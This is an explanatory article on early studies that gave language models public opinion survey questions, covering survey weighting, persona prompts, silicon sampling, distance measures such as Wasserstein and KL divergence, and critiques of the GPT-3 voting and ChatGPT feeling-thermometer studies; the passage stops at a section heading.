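# Language models as survey respondents: early studies of whether they reproduce human attitudes

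## How a language model is given an attitude survey

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Since 2022, researchers have given these models questions from public opinion surveys and compared the output with people's answers. Some wanted to know whether a model could stand in for human respondents, while others wanted to know whose opinions it reproduces when it isn't told whom to imitate. The early studies used models that are now obsolete, many of them versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, but researchers in 2026 still use the same designs and largely the same measures.

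### What an attitude survey measures

In an attitude survey, researchers ask a sample of people the same questions in the same words to estimate what a larger population thinks. The methodologist Robert Groves, in a definition that appears in *Survey Research Basics*, says the purpose of a survey is to produce "quantitative descriptors" of a population. No single person's answer matters much for that. The basic result is a response distribution, which is the share of respondents who chose each answer. Pollsters usually reduce it to a topline, one figure for the whole population, such as the percentage who approve of the president.

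Attitudes are harder to measure than age or income, because there is no record to check them against and because people's answers depend on how the question is worded. Keeter, in *Polling course overview*, gives an American example from 1994. In one poll, 55% agreed that military strength is the best way to ensure peace. When another poll at the same time asked people to choose between military strength and good diplomacy as the best way, only 36% chose military strength. So the human figure that researchers compare a model with applies to one particular wording of the question.

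The human survey result also depends on weighting. Pollsters try to draw a random sample, giving everyone a known chance of selection, but the people who agree to take part differ from those who don't. Suppose 40% of a population has a university degree, but graduates make up 60% of the respondents. The pollster then counts each graduate as 0.67 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.5. If 70% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates approve of some policy, the raw result is 58% and the weighted result is 52%. Real surveys adjust for many traits at once, often by raking, in which the statistician adjusts the weights to match one population total after another until the sample fits them all. According to Pew Research Center, raking needs only those totals, not data on each individual. A study that compares a model with unweighted respondents may be using a group that doesn't represent the intended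 population.

Four survey programmes supply much of the human data in this field. The oldest is the American National Election Studies (ANES), whose researchers have interviewed Americans before and after every presidential election since 1948. In 1964 the study introduced the feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm) on which people rate parties, politicians and groups, according to the Center for Political Studies at the University of Michigan. The General Social Survey (GSS) has covered a wider range of American life since 1972. Its topics include civil liberties, crime, morality, government spending and psychological well-being, according to NORC's *About the GSS*. Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel is a standing group of randomly recruited American adults who take surveys regularly, mostly online. Researchers use the World Values Survey to compare countries.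 Its teams have worked in more than 120 countries since 1981, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* page. Its eighth wave runs from 2024 to 2026.

### Why synthetic respondents looked attractive

People have become much less willing to answer surveys. Pew completed telephone interviews with 36% of the households it sampled in 1997 and 9% in 2012, as MarketingCharts reported. The rate then held steady for some years before falling to 7% in 2017 and 6% in 2018, according to Pew Research Center's *Response rates in telephone surveys have resumed their decline* (2019). Robocalls were probably one cause. Pew had by then moved most of its American polling to its online panel, where most nonresponse occurs before a survey is sent out. In the August 2026 wave, 92% of the 5,602 panelists sampled replied. But only 12% of the people Pew first approached had answered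 the recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited had agreed to join, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Multiplying these four rates gives the cumulative response rate of 3% reported in Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026).

A low response rate does not by itself make a poll wrong. In 1997, 2003, 2012 and 2016, Pew Research Center found little link between response rates and accuracy. Errors arise when the thing being measured is related to people's willingness to take part. People who volunteer, for example, answer surveys more readily, and standard weighting does not fully correct for this.

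Cost is the more certain problem. Pew Research Center says panelists receive an average of $11 per survey. At that rate, payments alone for a wave of 5,166 respondents would total about $57,000. The National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $14 million for the ANES study of the 2024 elections. Nicholas Valentino, one of the study's principal investigators, called reluctant respondents and shrinking funds "very significant threats" in the Institute for Social Research's *American National Election Studies finding ways to listen to American political voices* (2026). The American Political Science Association (APSA, 2026) warned that the government would damage research if it eliminated the NSF directorate that supports both the ANES and the GSS.

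A language model can answer a questionnaire thousands of times in an afternoon for very little money. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) distinguish three uses: testing a questionnaire before fieldwork, filling in answers people left blank, and replacing the people altogether. They consider replacement by far the riskiest, and they doubt that it saves as much money as it seems to. Online panels are still fairly cheap, and models are probably worst at imitating the populations that cost the most to reach.

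### How a model produces an answer

The model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it may be spread over several answers after a question about gun laws and a list of options.

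A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 1, it draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the most likely token, and at 0 the software always picks it. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. If a model gives "approve" a probability of 0.60 and "disapprove" 0.40, a researcher who asks the question many times will get a split of about 60/40 at temperature 1, 69/31 at 0.5, 55/45 at 2 and 100/0 at 0. Because the same model can produce all of these splits, a report of how much its answers vary means little without the temperature.

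A model's answers also depend on how it was trained. A base model has learned only to predict text, usually from an enormous collection of web pages and books. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since lists of questions also occur on web pages. An instruction-tuned model, such as a chatbot, has been trained further, often on human ratings of its output, to follow instructions and hold a conversation. This further training also changes the probabilities the model assigns to survey answers. For this reason, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) analysed the two kinds separately when they gave Pew's questions to nine models in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, although they could not always tell from the companies' descriptions which kind a model was.

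### Whom the model answers as

Every study in this field involves three decisions, and the first is whom the model should answer as. The researcher can simply ask the question without specifying a respondent. That suits an audit of the model's own tendencies, but the result is hard to interpret. If the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "approve", a researcher who compares this with a poll is treating it as the share of a population that approves. It could equally be an estimate of how likely one unknown speaker is to approve.

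The researcher can also name a group in a persona prompt, which is text that tells the model what kind of person to answer as. Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways of writing one. For a Democrat, the prompt could include an earlier multiple-choice question about party with "Democrat" as the answer, a short free-text reply to a biographical question, or an instruction to pretend to be a Democrat.

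The most elaborate option is to have the model answer as a detailed individual. The researcher takes a real respondent's age, sex, race, state, party and so on, and often turns them into a backstory, a persona prompt written in the first person. Repeating this for every respondent in a survey gives a silicon sample, a set of synthetic respondents with the same mix of traits as the human sample. The proportion of young people or churchgoers, for example, then doesn't depend on the model's training text, though the model may still not answer as such people would. In a matched-sample study, the researcher compares the two samples' answers.

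### How the question is put and the answer read

Most studies use multiple choice. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses what had become the standard format: the word "Question", the question itself, the options on separate lines labelled A, B, C and so on, and finally "Answer:", which a letter would naturally follow. The format is convenient, but a model's answer can depend on the letters and their order as well as on what the options mean.

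The prompt can also be an interview transcript that contains the interviewer's questions and the respondent's earlier replies, and stops where the next reply should come. This gives a base model a familiar kind of document to continue and supplies background information. The simplest prompt is an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016 I voted for", which works when only a few endings are plausible. Researchers must also decide whether to ask each question separately or include the earlier answers in the prompt. Asking separately keeps one answer from influencing the next, but Rothschild and colleagues expect it to make a synthetic respondent less consistent.

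There are two main ways to read the answer. One uses answer probabilities. Without having the model write anything, the researcher looks up the probability of each answer letter as the next token and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. If a model gives A 0.30, B 0.15, C 0.10 and D 0.05, with the other 0.40 on text that is not an answer, the recorded distribution is 50%, 25%, 17% and 8%. One query yields the whole distribution with no sampling noise, but the result leaves out the 0.40 probability that the model would write something else. Santurkar and colleagues also set aside the "refused" option and compared the models' refusal rates with people's separately.

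This method requires access to the model's token probabilities, which companies limit. OpenAI's interface gave Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, so they had to assign a small probability to any answer letter that was missing.

The alternative is to record the answer the model writes, as a pollster would record a person's. This works with any chatbot, but the output can include refusals, lectures and answers that are not on the list, and the researcher needs many runs to see a distribution. The two methods can also give different results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite work in which models' multiple-choice answers did not consistently reflect what the same models wrote freely.

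When a model answers as many personas, the way the researcher gets an answer from its probabilities can create or remove disagreement among them. Suppose the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.60 for each of 1,000 personas. If the researcher draws one answer per persona from those probabilities, about 600 approve. If the researcher records the most likely answer for each, all 1,000 approve.

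### Five levels of match

"The model matched the survey" can mean at least five things.

The least demanding test is whether the toplines match, for example whether 52% of synthetic respondents approve when 52% of people do. The second test is spread, or how much the answers differ from one another. Synthetic answers that vary less than human ones are called under-dispersed, and they can still match the human topline exactly.

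A model can match a survey's overall result and still get subgroups wrong. Suppose a population has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a measure. A model that puts support at 95% among Democrats and 5% among Republicans gets the overall figure of 50% right, but exaggerates the gap between the parties from 60 points to 90. Pew Research Center, which has tested synthetic answers for its own learning but does not report them as polls, similarly summarises the research as showing that the estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

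The fourth level is the correlation between answers. Social scientists usually want to know more than percentages, such as whether people who distrust the government also oppose vaccination, or how closely church attendance goes with views on abortion. Algorithmic fidelity, a common term in this literature, is how far a model's connections between ideas, attitudes and social background mirror those in human groups. A common measure of association is Cramér's V, which compares the counts in a table of two sets of answers with the counts expected if the two were unrelated. It runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one). In the party example, V between party and support is 0.60 among the people and 0.90 in the model. V has no sign, so a model that reversed the parties' positions, with Republicans favouring the measure and Democrats opposing it by the same margins, would also score 0.60.

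The last level of comparison is the individual, such as whether the synthetic copy of a particular woman in Ohio answers as she did. A perfect match at this level guarantees a match at every other level, but the reverse isn't true. For example, if a group splits 80/20 on a question and its synthetic members draw their answers at random in the same proportion, the group's distribution is exactly right, but only 68% of the synthetic members give the same answer as the person they copy (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

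For yes-or-no answers, studies sometimes report the tetrachoric correlation between the human and the synthetic answers. This estimates the correlation between two hidden leanings, one behind each answer. Each leaning is assumed to be continuous and normally distributed, and to produce a yes when it passes some threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is often higher than a reader might expect. When both sides split 50/50 and 80% of the pairs agree, the ordinary correlation is 0.60 and the tetrachoric one is 0.81. With the same split, a tetrachoric correlation of 0.90 corresponds to agreement in about 86% of pairs.

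### Measuring the distance between two distributions

The measures for comparing whole response distributions are less familiar than percentages and correlations, and each misses something. In the formulas below, p(i) and q(i) are the shares of option i in distributions P and Q, and k is the number of options.

The 1-Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving one respondent by one step on the scale costs one unit and the total is an average over all respondents. If F(i) and G(i) are the shares at or below option i in the two distributions, then

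W(P, Q) = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + … + |F(k − 1) − G(k − 1)|

Santurkar and colleagues chose it because survey options usually have an order. If everybody answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all", and a measure that ignores order cannot tell. They placed a final option such as "neither" at the average position of the others. Their alignment score divides the distance by its largest possible value, subtracts the result from 1 and averages over all the questions:

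alignment = 1 − W(P, Q) / (k − 1)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does ignore order. It measures how badly Q serves as a description of data that in fact follow P:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over i of p(i) × ln(p(i) / q(i))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), compares two answer distributions, P and Q, and is 0 when they are identical. It becomes infinite if Q gives no probability to an answer that occurs in P. Swapping P and Q changes the result, so a study has to state which distribution comes first. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put the model's distribution first and the census distribution second.

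They also used normalised entropy, which describes one distribution by itself, namely how evenly it covers the options:

H(P) = −(sum over i of p(i) × ln p(i)) / ln k

The normalised entropy H(P) is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all options are equally popular. The KL divergence of P from the uniform distribution U, which gives each of the k options an equal share, is KL(P‖U) = ln k × (1 − H(P)). Entropy differs from spread because it ignores the order of the options. A population split 40/10/10/40 between four options has the same entropy as one split 10/40/40/10, although the first is polarised and the second is clustered in the middle.

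An invented example illustrates these measures. A question has four options, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). Human respondents are polarised, model X gives only moderate answers, and model Y picks at random.

| | Share on options 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 (%) | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised entropy | Wasserstein distance to people | Alignment score | KL (model‖people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
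| People | 40 / 10 / 10 / 40 | 2.5 | 1.36 | 0.86 | – | – | – |
| Model X | 0 / 50 / 50 / 0 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1.61 |
| Model Y | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 2.5 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

The human respondents and both models have the same topline results, with a mean of 2.5 and exactly half supporting the proposal, so both models would look perfect on those figures alone. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, shows that model X's answers vary about a third as much as people's.

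Turning the human distribution into model X's requires moving 40 of every 100 people from option 1 to option 2 and another 40 from option 4 to option 3. That is 80 steps per 100 people, or a distance of 0.80. For model Y, only 15 people move at each end, so the distance is 0.30. Dividing each distance by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.73 for model X and 0.90 for model Y.

Model Y scores 0.90 out of a possible 1 without any information about the question or the people. The lowest possible score against this population is 0.50, which a model would get by always choosing the same extreme option. An alignment score of 0.8 or 0.9 is therefore hard to judge without knowing what random answers would have scored on the same questions. This matters in practice because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that many models drift towards uniform answers once the order of the options is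 randomised.

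## The first matched-sample study: GPT-3 and American voters

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) reported the first large matched-sample study in *Out of One, Many*. The six researchers, political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University, posted it as a preprint in September 2022, and *Political Analysis* published it in February 2023. They used GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI had released in 2020 and whose training text ended in 2019. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, reports that the paper has been cited more than 1,300 times.

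### Many biases in one model

Argyle and colleagues started from the idea that a model trained on the writing of many people has picked up many biases, including opposite ones. If the prompt reads like the words of a conservative churchgoer, the model continues with that slant, and if it reads like those of a young socialist, the slant reverses. Discussions of AI usually treat a model's bias as a single fault that its developers should correct, such as prejudice against some group. But these varied biases are useful to social scientists because they contain information about how groups differ.

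The researchers called this property algorithmic fidelity and proposed four criteria for judging it:

- Social science Turing test: people cannot tell the model's answers from comparable human ones.
- Backward continuity: a reader can work out from an answer the main traits that the persona prompt described.
- Forward continuity: the answer follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
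- Pattern correspondence: ideas, social background and behaviour are related to one another as they are in human data.

Argyle and colleagues set no pass mark for any of these criteria. They argued that the right statistic depends on the data and the discipline, and that the best evidence is repeated support across data sources, measures and groups. That is reasonable for a new method, but two readers can look at the same figures and disagree about whether the model passed. Some criteria are also easier to meet than others. A model that produced only stereotypes might do well on backward continuity, because a stereotyped answer makes the writer's party easy to guess. Pattern correspondence matters most for survey research.

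### Correcting the mix of speakers

GPT-3 learned largely from internet text, and the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of American voters. Silicon sampling is the researchers' correction for this. Let V be a vote and B a backstory. The overall vote is then

P(V) = sum over B of P(V | B) × P(B)

where P(V | B) is the probability of the vote given the backstory, and P(B) is how common that backstory is. Without a persona, the model's answer reflects the P(B) of its training text. The researchers replaced this with the P(B) of a representative survey by taking the backstories from real respondents, and left only P(V | B) to the model.

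Suppose conservatives produced 30% of the relevant training text but make up half of the voters, and the model gives a conservative a 90% chance of voting Republican and anyone else 10%. With the training text's mix of speakers, the Republican share is 34% (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). With the survey's mix, it is 50%. Much like weighting a human poll, this corrects the mix of groups but not errors within each group. If the model wrongly gives non-conservatives a 25% chance, the corrected share is 57.5%, and adding more backstories won't lower it. The method therefore depends on the accuracy of P(V | B), which the paper's three studies set out to test.

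### Four words about each party

The first study used an existing survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. For each of 2,107 respondents, the researchers wrote a backstory from the person's ideology, party, race, gender, income and age, and had GPT-3 continue it with a list. Given the backstory of a young, upper-class white man who was a strong Republican, GPT-3 described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. The researchers then paid 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists, 3,592 written by survey respondents and 4,083 by GPT-3.

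The judges thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists were written by people, a difference well within what chance would produce. They also guessed whether each writer was a Republican, a Democrat or an independent, and were right for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's. Random guessing would have been right for 33%.

The Turing test result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because four words give a judge very little information. The same judges thought a computer had produced 38% of the human-written lists. When they described the lists' contents, however, they found character traits in 72.6% of the human lists and 66.8% of GPT-3's. They also found social groups about 8 percentage points more often in GPT-3's lists, according to the *Supplementary Materials* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues.

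The printed examples suggest that one possible reason is that GPT-3 sometimes repeated the backstory. Given a conservative, white, male persona, it described Republicans as conservative, male, white and Christian. Given a liberal, female, poor persona, it described Democrats as liberal, young, female and poor. In both cases, three of the four words came from the prompt.

### Predicting presidential votes

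The second study is the one most often associated with the paper. It covered the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections and used ANES respondents. A full backstory had ten traits. The supplement gives this one for a respondent in 2016:

| Trait | Sentence in the backstory |
|---|---|
| Race | Racially, I am white. |
| Political discussion | I like to discuss politics with my family and friends. |
| Ideology | Ideologically, I am slightly conservative. |
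| Party | Politically, I am a weak Republican. |
| Church | I do not attend church. |
| Age | I am 26 years old. |
| Gender | I am a man. |
| Political interest | I am very interested in politics. |
| Patriotism | It makes me feel extremely good to see the American flag. |
| State | I am from Arkansas. |

The prompt ended with "In the 2016 presidential election, I voted for", and the researchers looked up the probability of each possible next token. They added up the probabilities of the tokens that indicated each candidate (for Trump, his two names and the words "Republican" and "conservative"), ignored all other tokens and rescaled the two totals to sum to 100%. For this man, the result was 77% for Trump and 23% for Clinton. The 2020 backstories had only eight traits, because the flag question and the respondents' states were not available.

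The researchers averaged the probabilities over all respondents to get the overall result. They counted any probability above 50% as a Republican vote when comparing each synthetic respondent with the person it was based on, so the man from Arkansas counted as a Trump voter. The table shows both sets of results. Pure independents are people who say they lean towards neither party.

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
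|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share, GPT-3 (%) | 39.1 | 43.2 | 47.2 |
| Republican share, ANES (%) | 40.4 | 47.7 | 41.2 |
| Tetrachoric correlation, everyone | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Same vote as the person copied, everyone (%) | 85 | 87 | 89 |
| Same vote, strong partisans (%) | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Same vote, independents leaning to a party (%) | 85 | 87 | 89 |
| Same vote, weak partisans (%) | 74 | 74 | 82 |
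| Same vote, pure independents (%) | 59 | 62 | 53 |
| Tetrachoric correlation, pure independents | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

GPT-3's overall vote shares were close to the respondents' in 2012 and less so afterwards. In 2020 it put Trump's share 6 points too high, which cut Biden's lead among these respondents from 17.6 points to 5.6. Yet the tetrachoric correlation between GPT-3's predictions and the respondents' votes was highest that year. This statistic allows the predictions and votes to have different overall shares, so a model can overstate one candidate's support across the whole sample and still score well.

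Agreement can also make a model look better than it is. If nearly everyone in a group votes for the same candidate, a model can match most of them by always naming that candidate. Argyle and colleagues therefore also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa for the whole sample was 0.69, 0.73 and 0.77 in the three elections. Among liberals in 2016, GPT-3 matched 95% of the votes, but kappa was only 0.25.

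The model predicted the votes of pure independents poorly in every year, and in 2020 its predictions had almost no relation to how they voted. The researchers pointed out that political scientists also find this group hard to predict. Pure independents know and care less about politics than other people, are less likely to vote, and are more torn between the parties.

### How much the model added

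The prompt included both party and ideology, which strongly predict how Americans vote. Even without a language model, simply assuming that everyone votes for the party they name would work very well for strong partisans. The researchers did not compare GPT-3 with this rule, though later studies have compared models with simple statistical baselines of this kind. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans, but between 53% and 62% of pure independents, for whom the rule makes no prediction and a coin toss would match 50%.

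The supplement also reports an ablation, an experiment in which the researchers removed parts of the backstory and measured how much worse the 2016 predictions became. Either party or ideology was enough for GPT-3 to predict votes, and party was the better predictor. Some traits, such as the respondent's state, made the predictions slightly worse. But when the researchers removed both party and ideology, the other eight traits together predicted votes better than any single trait did, so GPT-3 was combining information to some extent.

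The other is a comparison of five families of language model on the same task. The largest models did very well, but a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) did nearly as well as GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The task therefore probably requires little more than knowing which candidate belongs to which party.

Argyle and colleagues presented the 2020 result as a sign that GPT-3 might be useful for studying events after its training text ended. However, the prompt stated that Trump was the Republican candidate and Biden the Democratic one, so a model with no information about Biden could have matched "strong Democrat" in the backstory with "Democratic candidate" in the question. The test shows that GPT-3 could apply old voting patterns to a new election, but it provides little evidence about whether GPT-3 could predict a change in them.

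The result is still informative, because the researchers showed GPT-3 no examples of how respondents had voted, and its knowledge of the link between traits and votes came from its general training. But the study can't show how much of a high correlation reflects knowledge of American voters beyond their party.

### Eleven real answers and a twelfth

The third study tested whether GPT-3 could reproduce the relations among many variables. The prompt was an interview transcript with the speakers labelled "Interviewer" and "Me". The interviewer asks for the respondent's gender, offering "male" or "female", and "Me" gives the real respondent's answer. Further questions cover race, age, education, churchgoing, feelings about the flag, political discussion, political interest, ideology, party, whether the person voted, and for whom. In the supplement's example, a 29-year-old white man with a high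 school education has said that he is a strong Republican and voted for Trump. The last question is whether he ever attends religious services. The transcript stops after the label "Me", and GPT-3 supplies "yes".

The researchers put each of the twelve questions last in turn for GPT-3 to answer, for all 4,270 respondents to the 2016 ANES, at a temperature of 0.7. They analysed the 1,781 cases with complete answers from both the person and the model. They combined turnout and candidate into one item, which left eleven variables. For each pair of variables, they compared Cramér's V between the two human answers with Cramér's V between one human answer and GPT-3's answer to the other question. The mean difference was 0.026, which they called "a stunning correspondence".

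That figure averages positive and negative differences, which partly cancel out. Across all 110 comparisons in the supplement, the average difference, ignoring sign, is 0.054. The average V among the human respondents is 0.16, so GPT-3's typical error was about a third the size of a typical association. Guessing 0.16 for every pair would have given an average error of 0.07, slightly more than GPT-3's.

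Some of GPT-3's errors were large. V between political interest and discussing politics was 0.40 among people but 0.16 when GPT-3 supplied the answer about discussion. For ideology and churchgoing, V was 0.28 among people and 0.07 with GPT-3. GPT-3 reproduced the strongest human association, between party and vote, fairly well, with a V of 0.37 compared with 0.47 among people.

The comparisons involving age probably provide very little information. V cannot be negative, so even unrelated variables give a positive value by chance, and this chance value grows with the number of categories. If the researchers entered age in single years, as the results suggest, chance alone would produce a V of about 0.20 in a sample of this size. All the values for age, human and synthetic, lie between 0.18 and 0.24.

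A more basic objection is that the correlations may have come from the prompts. Each prompt contained up to eleven answers from a real person, and those answers were already correlated with one another. If GPT-3 had only turned the stated party into a vote, the synthetic votes would still have been related to race, churchgoing and patriotism in roughly the way party is among real people, even if the model had learned nothing about any of the three. The researchers also calculated V between pairs of GPT-3's answers and found a highly similar pattern, but GPT-3 had produced each of those answers from the same real ones.

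In the supplement's descriptive statistics, GPT-3's averages are often far off. GPT-3 made about 80% of the respondents male, when about half were, and gave them an average age of 35.5 instead of 50.1. Almost none of its respondents had a graduate degree, compared with about 20% of real respondents. About half of its voters chose "someone else" over Clinton and Trump, compared with about 10% of real voters. The second study could not have revealed this kind of error, because the researchers had discarded every token that did not indicate one of the two main candidates.

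Temperature also affected the results. At a temperature of 0.001, when GPT-3 almost always gives its most likely answer, it identified every respondent as white. The mean difference in V was 0.048 at that temperature and 0.029 at a temperature of 1. The researchers took these results as some evidence that the patterns were robust.

A wider test was less reassuring. Cummins reran the third study in 66 alternative configurations and correlated the associations in the human data with those in the synthetic data. The correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so the same study could look like a success or a failure depending on defensible choices about how to run the model.

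### What the researchers claimed

Argyle and colleagues wrote that in US politics researchers could "confidently" use a GPT-3 silicon sample to explore hypotheses before paying for human respondents. They suggested using it to try out question wordings, choose between measures, find relationships worth studying and plan the analysis. The final runs of their three studies cost $29, $75 and $1,428. A method used for piloting can be wrong fairly often and still save money, because researchers can catch its mistakes in the human survey that follows.

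The researchers did not claim that GPT-3 could simulate a particular person. They declined to report individual matches in the third study because answers drawn at random often differ from individuals' actual answers, even when the group's distribution is right. However, the correlations and agreement rates in the second study do compare individuals, and readers who know the paper for its correlations of 0.90 and above may think the researchers claimed more than they did.

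The researchers also said that anyone using the method must first establish fidelity for the model, the subject and the groups in question. This requires human data, so the method can replace a survey only where earlier surveys have shown that it works, and each new model needs its own test. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling (2026)* reports a test with OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and concludes that silicon sampling is still at an early stage and requires great caution. Researchers still use the idea of algorithmic fidelity, but with less confidence. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) calls the idea foundational but treats synthetic answers as needing explicit validation, and *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies that found mixed evidence.

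### Drawing the traits at random

Silicon sampling needs the traits of individual respondents, which a researcher may not have before running a survey. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to do without this individual data in *Random Silicon Sampling*. They took eight traits from the 2020 ANES and drew each one independently from its distribution in the whole sample. If 10% of respondents were strong Republicans and 10% were extremely liberal, about 1% of the synthetic respondents would be both, a combination that hardly exists in real life.

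They created 5,441 such respondents, as many as in the human sample, and asked GPT-3.5, a chat model, how each had voted. Biden's share was about 59% among the ANES respondents. The simulated share averaged 57.4% over ten random samples with scrambled traits, which was slightly more accurate than the 55.6% from a sample that copied real individuals.

This could happen if the model decided votes mainly by party. Drawing each trait separately preserves the shares of Democrats and Republicans, so almost any rearrangement of the other traits would leave the topline about the same. Sun and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 did rely heavily on party. In separate samples for each party, it gave Biden 99.96% of the Democrats' votes and Trump 99.22% of the Republicans', both more extreme than the real figures. James Bisbee and colleagues had reported similarly extreme synthetic answers in 2023. An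 accurate topline therefore doesn't show that the synthetic population is realistic.

But the random sample reproduced the human distribution on only one of ten ANES questions on other subjects, the one about reducing income inequality. Among Black respondents, 98% of the synthetic ones and 55% of the real ones said that growing racial and ethnic diversity makes the United States a better place to live. Among white respondents, the figures were 87% and 54%. Sun and colleagues suggested, without testing it directly, that OpenAI's training had pushed the model towards harmless answers on sensitive subjects, which would affect GPT-3.5 more than a base model such as GPT-3.

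In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) repeated the procedure on the same ten questions with three newer models. They measured the gap from the human answers by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence that runs from 0 (identical) to 1. GPT-4.1-mini came closest, with an average of 0.090, but all three models still leaned towards socially desirable answers. They also found that most of the profiles' influence on the answers came from party and political ideology.

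## Matched-sample studies with chat models: averages, spread and correlations

GPT-3 was a base model, and its best results came from a choice between two candidates. In 2023, five political scientists at Vanderbilt University gave the chat model ChatGPT the harder task of answering as thousands of ANES respondents and rating parties and social groups on the 0-to-100 feeling thermometer (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*). Its average ratings were close to those of the human respondents, but it was much worse at reproducing the spread of their ratings and the links between their traits and opinions.

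### Feeling thermometers from ChatGPT

The researchers took 7,530 people from the 2016 and 2020 ANES and wrote a persona prompt for each. The prompt addressed the model as "you" and gave the year and the person's age, marital status, race, gender, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. The researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo to rate 16 groups from that person's perspective and to add an explanation and a confidence level for each score. They ran every persona about 30 times at a temperature of 1, which produced roughly 3.6 million scores. The ANES had asked about only 11 of the 16 groups, so the comparison covers those 11.

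Bisbee and colleagues considered this an easy test because the subject was American politics, the survey is one of the best known in the country, and both elections took place before the model's training cutoff. The model did significantly worse when they tried other questions and surveys.

Every synthetic average fell within one human standard deviation of the ANES average. This is a generous margin, because one standard deviation on these questions is about 20 points on a 100-point scale. The groups also came out in nearly the same order, from the coldest ratings to the warmest, which is more impressive.

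The scores varied too little, especially those for racial and religious groups. Averaging the 30 runs did not cause this, because the researchers measured spread using a single run per person.

They also found large errors within the parties. Synthetic Democrats rated liberals more warmly, and conservatives less warmly, than real Democrats did. Synthetic Republicans were also too extreme, particularly Black Republicans. These errors were typically 10 to 20 points, and they make American society look more hostile than it is. They have little effect on the overall averages because one party's overly warm ratings of a group offset the other's overly cold ones.

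A model's scores can vary too little overall even when it places the parties too far apart, because the total variance is the sum of the variance between groups and the variance within them. Suppose real Democrats rate the Democratic Party 70 on average and real Republicans rate it 30, with a standard deviation of 25 within each group. If the groups are equally large, the overall standard deviation is 32. If a model gives averages of 75 and 25, with a standard deviation of only 8 within each group, its overall standard deviation is 26. The overall average is 50 in both cases, but the model has widened the gap between the parties from 40 points to 50 and removed most of the disagreement within them.

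Newer models can have the same problem with different material. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010 in which shoppers responded to promotions for three brands of instant noodles. The models predicted brand choices well, and the best one tracked the differences between promotions with a correlation of 0.96. Several models also came fairly close to the human averages for the number of packs bought, but none reproduced the distribution. The best model's average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 1.47 packs. Always predicting the distribution for the whole experiment, regardless of the promotion, did better, with a distance of 0.64.

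### Planning a study from synthetic answers

Argyle and colleagues had suggested using silicon samples to plan human surveys. Planning often includes a power calculation, which estimates how many people a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect. That number depends directly on the spread of responses, so under-dispersion is most obviously harmful here.

Bisbee and colleagues worked through an example. In 2012, Americans who identified with a party rated it 47.4 points above the opposing party on average. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether this gap has since grown. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, the required number of people is approximately

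n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / effect)²

In the 2016 and 2020 ANES data, the gap was 7.8 points wider than in 2012, with a standard deviation of 31.4, so the formula gives 127 people. In ChatGPT's answers, the gap was 12.5 points wider, with a standard deviation of 16.1, so the formula gives 13. The researchers' more exact calculation, which allows for small samples, gives 129 and 16.

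The small standard deviation alone cuts the estimated sample size by a factor of 3.8, and the exaggerated effect cuts it by a further factor of 2.6. A researcher who trusted the synthetic data and recruited 16 people would have about a 15% chance of detecting the real change instead of 80%. Even a significant result would be misleading, because with 16 people the change in the sample would have to be about 17 points to reach significance, more than twice its real size.

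Asking for more certainty doesn't help. At 99% power, the ANES figures call for 299 people and ChatGPT's for 35.

### Regression coefficients

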